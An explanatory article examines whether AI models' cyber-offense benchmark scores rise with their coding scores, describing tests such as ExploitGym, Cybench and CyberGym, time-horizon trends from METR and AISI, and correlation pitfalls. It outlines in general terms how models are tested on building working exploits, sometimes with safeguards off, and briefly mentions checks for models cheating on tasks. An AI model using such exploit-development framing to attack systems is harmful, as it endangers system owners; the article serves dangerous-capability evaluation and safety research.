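# Do AI models' cyber scores rise in step with their coding scores?

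## Cyber tests, coding tests and why their relation matters

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write and repair software. They can also look for weaknesses in it and turn them into attacks. Researchers measure the two abilities with separate tests. A coding score is a model's result on a test of general software work, such as fixing bugs or porting a program to another language. A cyber score is its result on a test of computer security tasks, offensive or defensive. Both scores have risen steeply over successive generations of models, which raises the question of whether they rise together, and in what sense.

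OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 42.4% of ExploitGym, a cyber test that requires working attacks on known software weaknesses, and on 57.9% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. Could someone who knew only the coding score have predicted the cyber score?

The current scores don't show whether cyber and coding results rise together. Percentages on different tests share no scale, so the gap of 15.5 points doesn't mean that Astra programs better than it hacks; ExploitGym may have harder tasks. A forecaster would need to know how earlier models did on both tests, and whether the ones that gained on coding also gained on cyber. There is some reason to expect a link, because both tests require the model to work through many steps at a command line, and a model that misreads error messages or gives up early will do badly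 on either. But *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) argues that building an attack also takes precise reasoning about how a running program lays out its memory, and a programmer fixing a broken web form may never need that.

OpenAI produced both of Astra's figures itself. Much of the other evidence comes from four outside organizations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, using its own security puzzles and simulated networks. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese company's model, gives cyber and coding scores for several models side by side. METR is a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks that models can complete, and its researchers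 have also tested models for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Epoch AI is a research group that collects and combines other people's results. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) merges about fifteen cyber tests into one index.

### What a cyber test asks for

Quizzes are the tests furthest from a real attack. The model gives written answers to multiple-choice or open questions about security, and a grader compares them with a key or marking guide. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, separates these knowledge tests from tests in which a model must use tools to act, because a model may be able to describe an attack that it couldn't carry out.

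Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks require a model to act. They come from contests in which human teams break into deliberately flawed systems to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of them from professional-level competitions, in categories such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The model gets a short description, some files and a Linux machine on which it can run commands. In one task, the target is a login page that asks for a one-time password. The files leak a username and password, and a flaw in how the page compares values lets an attacker skip the one-time password. The model's copy of the files contains only a dummy flag, so it has to attack the real server, and a program then checks whether it has obtained the right string. The fastest human team needed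 2 minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest.

Contest organizers plant the flaws in CTF tasks, usually in small programs, whereas *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,507 flaws that shipped in 188 open-source projects. In its task, called vulnerability reproduction, the model receives the code from before the repair and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The evaluators run the input on the unrepaired and repaired versions of the program, both built with checks that halt the program when it misuses memory. To succeed, the input must crash the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. Testing the repaired version screens out inputs that crash the program through a different bug that the repair didn't fix.

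If the evaluators withhold the description, the task becomes vulnerability discovery, in which the model has to find a weakness itself. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a newer test with 920 tasks, requires the model to discover a vulnerability, reproduce it and then repair it.

An attacker wants a program to do more than crash, such as hand over a file or run the attacker's own code. Turning a known weakness into that kind of control is called exploit development. ExploitGym, the source of Astra's 42.4%, tests this skill on 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model starts with the source code, a description of the weakness and an input that triggers it, and must get the target to run code with privileges it should not have. The evaluators check this with a flag that the model cannot read by any legitimate route. A second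 AI agent then reviews the record of the attempt to judge whether the attack used the intended weakness rather than an easier one nearby.

ExploitGym gives no partial credit. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object to all-or-nothing scoring because it hides where a model got stuck. They split the path to a full exploit into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty line of code, through crashing the program and reading or writing its memory, up to running arbitrary code, and they check each one automatically. ExploitBench covers only 41 bugs, all in V8, with the browser engine's usual defenses switched on. Its starting materials also differ from ExploitGym's, since the model sees the patch that fixed the bug but gets no input that triggers it. So even within exploit development, two scores for the same model can measure rather different things.

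Cyber ranges come closest to an actual intrusion. A range is a simulated network of several machines, with weaknesses arranged so that each successful step makes the next one possible. The model receives a foothold on the network and an objective, and must find and carry out the whole attack by itself. AISI scores its ranges by how many steps the model completes. The Frontier Model Forum points out that ranges aren't fully realistic either, because usually nobody is defending the network.

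### What a coding test asks for

The best-known coding test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the project's code and the text of a user's bug report or feature request. It must change the code so that the problem goes away, and automated tests that it has not seen decide whether it did. (CyberGym starts from much the same materials, a repository and a written description, though it asks for an input that breaks the program instead of a change that mends it.)

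SWE-bench Pro also uses real engineering tasks from public GitHub projects, which the model must solve without help, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The company blog Digital Applied (2026) reports that it is harder than SWE-bench Verified because the fixes are larger and spread over several files, and that its tasks are less likely to have leaked into training data.

Terminal-Bench, the source of Astra's 57.9%, tests operating a computer more than editing a codebase. The model gets a command line on an isolated machine and a written task, such as building a program from source or repairing a misconfigured server. Automated tests then check the state of the machine after the model has finished.

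All of this material is public or closely resembles public material, so a model may have seen the answers during training. Evaluators usually address this with held-out tests. One is PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. In it, the model must rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the rewritten tool passes.

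### How to read a score

Most of these scores are the share of tasks, or of steps within tasks, that the model completed. The highest achievable score is not always 100%. ExploitGym's developers estimated, in correspondence with Epoch AI, that only 60–70% of its vulnerabilities allow an attacker to run code in the default setting. A model near that limit has little room left to improve, so a flat score would reflect the test's limit more than the model's ability.

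Success also depends on how many tries the model gets. The standard measure is pass@1, the success rate when each attempt counts separately, while pass@4 counts a task as solved if any of four attempts works. Real models don't have the same chance of success on every attempt at every task. If they did, with chance p per attempt, k attempts would solve a task with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved 55.9% of the tasks in a reverse-engineering test in one attempt and 68.7% within four, whereas the formula would give about 96%. Most of Sol's failures must have been on tasks that it failed repeatedly. Evaluators also use different numbers of attempts. Epoch AI's inventory includes an OpenAI set of CTF tasks scored at pass@12, which can't be meaningfully compared with a pass@1 coding score.

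A language model on its own only produces text. To run commands, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the commands to a machine, returns the output and keeps track of earlier steps. Because a better scaffold can raise an unchanged model's score, Lee and Brumley run every model through the same simple scaffold and, separately, through its developer's own command-line product. CAISI likewise uses one basic scaffold for most of its tests. It warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in scaffold, instructions and budget.

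The budget is usually a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write during a task (a token is a word or a piece of one). CAISI allows a million tokens per task on PortBench and on its own set of CTF puzzles, and half a million on SWE-bench Verified, counting text the model reads for less than text it writes. ExploitGym instead sets a two-hour limit, and ExploitBench allows 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley prefer turns because a time limit penalizes models whose provider is slow that day. A hard exploit may need far more tokens, time or turns than a routine bug fix, so a small budget could lower cyber scores without affecting coding scores.

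Finally, the tested model may differ from the one the public gets. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitGym without its production safeguards, the filters that block dangerous requests in the commercial product. CAISI also tested the American models with the developers' filters off, to measure the most the models can do. Open-weight models are simpler to test this way because anyone can download their parameters and run them without going through a company server that could filter requests. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines.

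### What depends on the answer

If coding scores track cyber scores closely, they could serve as an easy early warning of a model's hacking ability. Developers advertise coding scores at nearly every launch, while cyber scores are harder to find, partly because a fair test may need special access to a version without safeguards. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2, it published coding results but, as CAISI notes, no cyber results. Anyone who wanted to judge the model's hacking ability that day had to rely mostly on its coding ability. Some developers already treat coding ability as evidence of cyber ability. The Frontier Model Forum's list of cyber benchmarks that its members cite includes SWE-bench Verified, an ordinary bug-fixing test that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all use.

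The relation also affects what a developer can choose to build. If training can improve coding ability without improving cyber ability, a company could sell a model that is excellent at programming but mediocre at hacking. If it can't, every improvement to the coding product also improves a potential weapon, and the company has to control who may use it for what. Anthropic currently relies on that kind of control. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with Fable available to everyone under strong cybersecurity safeguards and Mythos available by application to organizations doing legitimate security work. A company that releases open weights cannot split its product this way, because users who run the model themselves can get around the safeguards. Whether coding ability can grow without cyber ability therefore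 matters most for open-weight models.

Current safety rules rest on the assumption that separate cyber tests are needed, though the tests are expensive and a sufficiently tight correlation with coding scores might seem to make them redundant. OpenAI applies its "Critical" cyber rating to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in many well-defended real systems, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal. None of the coding tests above includes either task. The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on any single cyber test for such a decision, let alone a coding test. Even a strong correlation describes how models behave on average, whereas a developer has to decide whether to release a particular model, which may be an exception.

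## What it means for two scores to rise together

A statement that cyber scores rise in step with coding scores could mean any of four things:

1. Both scores rise over time.
2. Both scores grow at the same rate.
3. On a given day, the models that rank high on one test also rank high on the other.
4. A model that is unusually good at one skill for its release date is also unusually good at the other.

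Each of these can be true while the next one is false.

Both scores have risen. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models handled apprentice-level security tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks was under 5% in late 2023 and has since passed 40%. But these figures don't show which skill grew faster, because the first is measured by task difficulty and the second by success rate.

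One possible common unit is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimates how long a cyber expert would need for each task in one of its security test suites. It warns that time horizons predict performance only roughly, since models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly. Suppose that over two years the coding horizon grows from 10 minutes to 160, and the cyber horizon from 10 minutes to 40. Both have risen, but the coding horizon has doubled every 6 months and the cyber horizon every 12.

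Equal growth, in turn, doesn't mean that the same models lead. Imagine three companies that each release one model a year, with these percentage scores:

| Company | Coding, year 1 | Cyber, year 1 | Coding, year 2 | Cyber, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 90 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

Every company gains 40 points on each test, so coding and cyber scores grow at the same rate. But in each year, the model with the highest coding score has the lowest cyber score.

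Models that lead on both tests may do so only because they are newer. Suppose an evaluator tests four models on the same day. They were released at three-month intervals, and their predicted scores, based on the usual trend, are 20, 30, 40 and 50 on both tests. They actually score 23, 27, 43 and 47 on coding, and 17, 33, 37 and 53 on cyber. On both tests, each model scores higher than the one released before it. But every model that beats its predicted coding score falls short of its predicted cyber score, and vice versa.

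This matters less when the models' release dates are closer together. Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?*, a statistical study of a public leaderboard, that comparing models within one release window holds the time trend fixed. Among models released in the same month, ranking high is nearly the same as scoring well for the release date.

Evaluators can express a deviation from trend in months. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). If models that are unusually good at cyber for their date are also unusually good at coding, both models should have been ahead of the coding trend too. This could be true even if coding scores generally grew twice as fast as cyber scores, so the fourth claim isn't just a stronger version of the second.

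### Three ways to calculate a correlation

The usual measure of how closely two sets of scores go together is the Pearson correlation. For coding scores x and cyber scores y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where each sum runs over all the models. It lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive if models above the average on coding are mostly above the average on cyber. For the six models in the table, r = 2,000/2,800 = 0.714, which most people would call a strong correlation. Within either year taken alone, r is −1.

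Pearson's r depends on how closely the points follow a straight line, however steep the line is. If cyber scores rose exactly one point for every ten-point rise in coding scores, r would be 1. A high r is therefore no evidence that the two scores grow at the same rate.

The Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks. If no two models tie, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

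where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The six models in the table give 1 − 96/210 = 0.54. Epoch AI uses rank correlations when it compares benchmarks, because scores on two tests seldom follow a straight line, especially once one of them flattens out near its maximum.

Neither formula takes any account of when the models came out. The partial correlation does. With t as the release date, it is

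r(xy·t) = (r(xy) − r(xt)·r(yt)) / √[(1 − r(xt)²)(1 − r(yt)²)]

The partial correlation equals the correlation between the deviations that remain after fitting a straight line through each score against release date, so it is the natural measure of the fourth claim. In the table, r(xt)·r(yt) is 0.857, and the partial correlation is (0.714 − 0.857)/(1 − 0.857) = −1. The two scores are therefore perfectly negatively correlated when the year is held fixed, even though their pooled correlation is 0.714.

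### The shared time trend

San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* discusses a well-known example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen steadily, so when the sea is higher than average, bread tends to be more expensive than average. Nobody thinks either one causes the other.

Test scores can behave in the same way. Suppose that cyber and coding skill each gain 10 points per generation over six generations, and that noise with a standard deviation of 5 also moves each score up or down. The noise in one score is independent of the noise in the other, so a model that gets lucky on coding is no likelier to get lucky on cyber. The trend alone takes the values 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, which have a variance of 291.7. The noise adds 5² = 25 to the variance of each score but, on average, nothing to the covariance between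 them. The expected correlation is therefore about

291.7 / (291.7 + 25) = 0.92

although the deviations from trend are entirely unrelated.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study that builds a price index for AI services, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between release date and overall capability across 757 models. If cyber and coding scores each correlated that strongly with release date and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at roughly 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77. A correlation of 0.77 between the two scores, across models from many different years, would therefore be weak evidence of any further link. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about benchmarks that span a wide range of dates.

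There are two common ways to remove the trend. One is to detrend the scores by fitting a line through each against time, then correlate what is left over. In the six-generation example, each score correlates with time at about 0.96, so the numerator of the partial correlation formula is 0.92 − 0.96 × 0.96, or about zero, as expected. The other way is to correlate the changes from one release to the next. Each change is the steady 10 points, plus the new model's noise, minus the old model's noise. The 10 points are the same every time, so they don't affect the correlation, and its expected value is again zero.

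Both methods lose precision. Six scores yield only five changes, and each change contains the noise of two results, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 7 instead of 5. A lucky score also raises one change and lowers the next, so the five changes aren't independent. Detrending is little better. With six models and no real link, the partial correlation averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.5. About one time in twenty it is above 0.88 or below -0.88, so a forecaster who found a partial correlation of 0.7 could not rule out chance.

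The methods can also fail to remove all of the trend. If both scores follow an S-shaped curve, a straight line fits both badly in the same places, so what remains after subtracting it is correlated. Comparing changes between releases has a similar problem when releases are unevenly spaced, because a model released after a ten-month gap will tend to show a bigger gain on everything than one released after two months.

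A more basic difficulty is that the forecaster partly wants to know about the trend itself. Zhu, who detrended twelve benchmarks by release date, stresses that the date-related part of a score contains real progress, because later models come with newer data, algorithms and training. If better coding produces better hacking, and both rise smoothly, subtracting the trend removes most of the evidence for that link. A partial correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that the skills are unconnected.

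Zhu's result shows how hard it is to be precise. A general factor (a single statistical dimension behind many test scores) accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the twelve benchmarks shared before detrending and 59.6% afterwards. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point fall ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, even though Zhu had 96 model configurations, far more than most comparisons of cyber and coding scores have.

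### Few models, and related ones

The standard way to put an interval around a correlation is due to the statistician Ronald Fisher. It converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which varies in an approximately normal way with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). The 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), and the formula r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1) turns its two ends back into correlations.

If seven models have a correlation of 0.8, z is 1.10 and the standard error is 1/√4 = 0.5. The interval for z runs from 0.12 to 2.08, which corresponds to an r of 0.12 to 0.97. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a barely detectable relation to a nearly perfect one. Fifty models with the same correlation would give an interval from 0.67 to 0.88. Holding release date fixed widens the interval as much as losing one model would, because the standard error becomes 1/√(n − 4). A partial correlation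 of 0.8 among seven models has an interval from −0.03 to 0.98, which includes zero.

Even these intervals are too narrow if some of the models are related. Fisher's formula assumes independent observations, but models from one family often share training data and methods, and sometimes a base model. If a company's flagship is strong at both skills, its smaller sibling probably is too, so including both adds less information than including two unrelated models. In an extreme case, twelve models might be four families of three nearly identical models. The formula would give a standard error of 0.33 for twelve models, but the standard error should be 1 because there are effectively only four observations.

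Zhu's leaderboard lists some models several times, once for each setting of how long they reason before answering. Keeping one entry per model changed the fall in the general factor's share from 14.9 points to 24.1, so the result depended a good deal on what counted as one observation. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, dealt with this problem by resampling their 53 models, which belong to 31 families. To get an interval for the correlation, they repeatedly drew whole families at random and recalculated it each time, which kept models from the same family together. They also repeated their analysis separately for models from before and after October 2024, which narrows the range of dates in each group, and their main findings held in both.

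Model size can create a correlation, just as release dates can. A developer may release small, medium and large versions of a model on the same day, and the large one will usually do better at everything. A correlation between their scores then mostly reflects size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured this effect on 4,395 open models and 19 sets of reasoning questions. The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve that predicted each score from the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and correlated the deviations from it. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few of the correlations became slightly negative.

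The same adjustment is hard to make for the leading commercial models because most developers don't publish parameter counts. An evaluator can restrict the comparison to flagships, but that leaves fewer models and so widens the intervals. Kearns gives a reason to distrust the intervals altogether. They assume that the models are a random sample from a stable population, but companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the population changes from year to year.

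### From a correlation to a byproduct

People who cite the correlation often want to conclude that cyber skill is a byproduct of coding skill, which is a causal claim. Anthropic took a similar view of Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company did not explicitly train the model's cyber abilities, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

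To get from "the scores correlate" to "cyber skill is a byproduct of coding skill", one needs at least five premises:

1. *Models with higher coding scores tend to have higher cyber scores.* If both scores rise over time, this will be true across generations. If the same models lead on both tests, it will be true on a given day as well.
2. *The association is not just an effect of release date or model size.* The best support would be that models unusually good at coding for their date are also unusually good at cyber. A shared ranking also helps, provided that the models are of similar age and size.
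3. *The two tests measure different skills.* None of the four claims supports this. If a cyber test is partly a coding test, the scores will correlate on every measure.
4. *Better coding skill causes better cyber skill.* None of the four claims supports this either.
5. *Coding skill accounts for most of the cyber gains, with little contribution from separate cyber training.* Equal growth rates fit this premise, but only loosely. A byproduct could grow more slowly than its source, and two skills that a company trains separately could happen to grow at the same rate.

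Even when two tests have very different names, the assumption that they measure different skills needs checking. Desai and colleagues looked at benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests. They found that a shared format, such as multiple choice or written answers graded by another model, predicted a high correlation between two benchmarks' scores better than a shared subject did. Many cyber and coding tests also share a format, since both put the model at a command line and check the result automatically.

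The main alternative to the causal premise is that coding and cyber gains have a common cause. *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's proposal that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once one takes that cause into account. A bigger training run, better general reasoning or more persistence on long tasks could each be a common cause of cyber and coding gains. Anthropic's explanation is partly of this type, because it lists reasoning and autonomy alongside code. If general reasoning drives both skills, a developer that held back on coding but kept improving reasoning would still produce a model that was better at hacking.

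Sober offered bread prices and sea levels as a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle, since each rises for its own reasons. Coding and cyber scores could also rise together without either skill helping the other, if separate teams at an AI company made steady progress on each.

Even if the same models are ahead of trend on both tests, that would not show that improving one skill improves the other, because a company with an unusually large budget could be ahead on both for that reason alone. Zhu and Kearns both acknowledge that they can't draw causal conclusions from leaderboard scores, however carefully they adjust them. Testing for a causal link requires changing the training for one skill and keeping everything else the same.

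In the simplest version of the experiment, a developer makes two copies of a model, then trains one on ordinary bug fixing and the other, for the same amount, on something unrelated, such as translation. If only the first copy improves on cyber tests, the coding training has improved cyber skill. If the first copy improves only on coding, then coding skill did not produce cyber skill, at least for that kind and amount of training. The developer would also have to remove security work from the bug-fixing material, because ordinary code repositories contain many fixes for vulnerabilities, and training on those would teach both skills at once.

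## Whether cyber and coding ability have grown at the same rate

Evaluators usually compare growth rates on cyber and coding tests using time horizons, which measure performance on both in terms of human working time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and other researchers have since applied it to cyber tasks.

### From human working time to a doubling time

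The estimate takes four steps:

1. *Time people on each task.* METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to work as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable timings, it mostly relies on expert estimates.
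2. *Run the model on the same tasks.* METR makes six attempts per task, and reviewers look for cases in which the model cheated.
3. *Fit a curve* that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, then read off the length at which the chance is 50% or 80%.
4. *Repeat this for the best models of each period* and fit an exponential trend through their horizons against release date.

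The curve in the third step is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's 50% horizon, it can be written as

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^a]

where a sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/a). tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. That makes a about 0.82, and the curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance on a task that takes a person eight hours.

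These chances are averages over many tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The trend in the fourth step is a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ h = c + d/D

where d is the release date, c is a constant and D is the doubling time. As a two-model example, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 137 minutes in August. That is 0.57 of a doubling in 3.7 months, so D is about six and a half months. If a is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both have the same doubling time. METR does find very similar trends at the two thresholds, which makes it more reasonable to compare one group's 80% trend with another's 50% trend.

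### AISI's cyber trend and METR's software trend

AISI published success rates for both skills in its Trends Report of December 2025. On apprentice-level cyber tasks, which call for less than a year's experience, the best model's success rate rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. (The report's summary starts from early 2024 instead, at just over 10%.) On hour-long software tasks, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

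The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose at least tenfold on the cyber tasks and at least twelvefold on the software tasks. These gains are similar, but converting them to growth rates requires knowing a for each set of tasks. A tenfold rise in the odds lengthens the horizon about 17 times if a is 0.82, and 100 times if a is 0.5. AISI also sorted the cyber tasks by the experience they require, and the software tasks by how long experts thought they would take.

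The same report does give a time horizon for cyber, meaning the length of task that models complete with a 50% success rate. It grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound.

AISI revised that figure sharply in May 2026. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a suite of self-contained tasks in which the model must find and exploit a weakness, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. With an 80% success threshold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

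AISI then fitted a trend starting in late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. By February 2026 the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with AISI's estimate of 8 months three months earlier. The estimate probably changed partly because of newer models and partly because the trend started later, since the chart in the Trends Report went back to early 2023.

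There are so few models at the frontier that a single one could have produced the faster trend. AISI checked by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range doesn't account for errors in the human times or for chance in which tasks the suite includes, so it isn't a confidence interval.

AISI used METR's results to calculate a doubling time for software, also at 80% success and starting in late 2024. It was 4.2 months, which is within the leave-one-out range for cyber. At these rates, the cyber horizon grows by a factor of 5.9 in a year and the software horizon by a factor of 7.2.

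Neither figure includes Claude Mythos Preview. On AISI's suite, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored well above the cyber trend, but AISI could not say how far above, because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortens that doubling time only slightly, to 4 months, but METR warns that its suite gives unreliable horizons above 16 hours. Both suites have too few hard tasks to show whether Mythos Preview's cyber ability rose more sharply than its coding ability.

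### Cyber trends that start in 2019

Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to 552 tasks, ranging from one-line terminal commands to CTF puzzles that took the fastest human team up to 25 hours. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 50% success doubled about every 5 months, compared with 7 months in METR's study of software. The best models of mid-2025 reached 50% success on six-minute tasks.

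This is the main result in which cyber grew faster than coding, and it is fragile. Peters, a software engineer who paid for the project personally, gave each model one attempt per task and estimated most of the human times with help from an AI model. The trend rests on seven models, none of them released between March 2022 and June 2024. A five-month doubling time, extended back from a six-minute horizon in June 2025, gives OpenAI's GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.03 seconds in November 2019. None of the tasks was close to that short, so the early part of the trend is largely extrapolation. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) later described a planned follow-up with several attempts per task, time estimates from a security professional and more real vulnerabilities, because all the longer tasks had come from CTF contests.

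Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, published a more careful study in 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Much of the disagreement with Peters over the long-run rate probably comes from the starting point, since Lyptus gave GPT-2 a horizon of 30 seconds, about 900 times what Peters's trend implies. The rate since 2024 doesn't depend on GPT-2, so it is better evidence about current growth.

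METR's software estimates also depend on the period. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a LessWrong post, gives a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023. The table groups the estimates by period.

| Models released | Success threshold | Software doubling time | Cyber doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
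| Since 2019 | 50% | 7 months | 5 months (Peters's study) or 9.8 months (Lyptus) |
| Since 2023 (software) or 2024 (cyber) | 50% | 4.3 months | 5.7 months |
| Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 4.7 months |

Apart from Peters's result, software grew faster in every row. Small differences in doubling time compound, so over six years a horizon that doubles every 7 months grows by a factor of about 1,250, and one that doubles every 9.8 months grows by a factor of about 160. The three rows aren't independent, however, because METR supplied the software results for all of them.

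METR's software trend has since become even faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results in November, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

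There is no comparable cyber horizon for Astra. AISI's newest evidence is from a single cyber range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra solved the range in every completed run, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. That is a large advance, but a doubling time can't be calculated from one range. Counting steps within a range doesn't help, because steps take different amounts of time. In an earlier AISI study of a simulated corporate network, the best run completed 22 of 32 steps, which AISI equated to only about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need.

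### Software horizons have been longer since mid-2025

Two skills can grow at the same rate from different starting points. In comparisons from mid-2025 onwards, models have managed longer software tasks than cyber tasks, though the size of the gap varies widely between studies.

In mid-2025, the gap between cyber and software horizons was very large. Peters's best models had a cyber horizon of six minutes, while METR's figures for o3's software horizon range from 92 to about 110 minutes. AISI's result for Sonnet 4.5, released a few months later, suggests a much smaller gap. A comment in the *tdko's Shortform* thread gives Sonnet 4.5's 50% software horizon as 113 minutes, between those of o3 and GPT-5. Those two models had 80% software horizons of 20 and 25 minutes, so Sonnet 4.5's was probably in that range too, which is only about one and a half times the 16-minute cyber horizon AISI found.

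The gap for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, is in between. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, a summary of a newsletter by Jack Clark, gives the model's cyber horizon in the Lyptus study as 3.2 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's software estimate as about 12 hours, nearly four times as long. But the software estimate's 95% interval is 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true ratio could be below 2 or above 20.

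The gap between software and cyber horizons went from more than fifteenfold to one and a half and back to fourfold within a year, which suggests that it is mostly a product of how it was measured. The choice of people to time matters most. Peters took the longest tasks from Cybench, used the time of the first team to solve each one in a contest, and estimated the times for other tasks from those. Elite teams are fast, so this method makes the tasks, and therefore the models' horizons, look short. In a comment on LessWrong, Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap with METR's software results. METR's timings err in the opposite direction. Its contractors have little background in each task, and METR thinks they probably take longer than a professional doing equivalent work in their own job. Both choices make software horizons look longer relative to cyber horizons.

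ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between individual workers would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If cyber timings are equally uncertain, opposite errors in the two suites could create a fivefold gap between skills that are actually equal. That could explain the gap for Opus 4.6, but not all of the one in Peters's study. The token budget could account for some of the rest, since a larger one more than tripled the cyber horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex in the Lyptus study.

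Peters also suggests reasons hacking might really be harder for models. An attacker often has to explore for a long time with little feedback, and one wrong step can ruin an exploit, whereas a programmer usually gets an error message and another chance. These reasons are plausible, but no study here separates their effects from those of timing.

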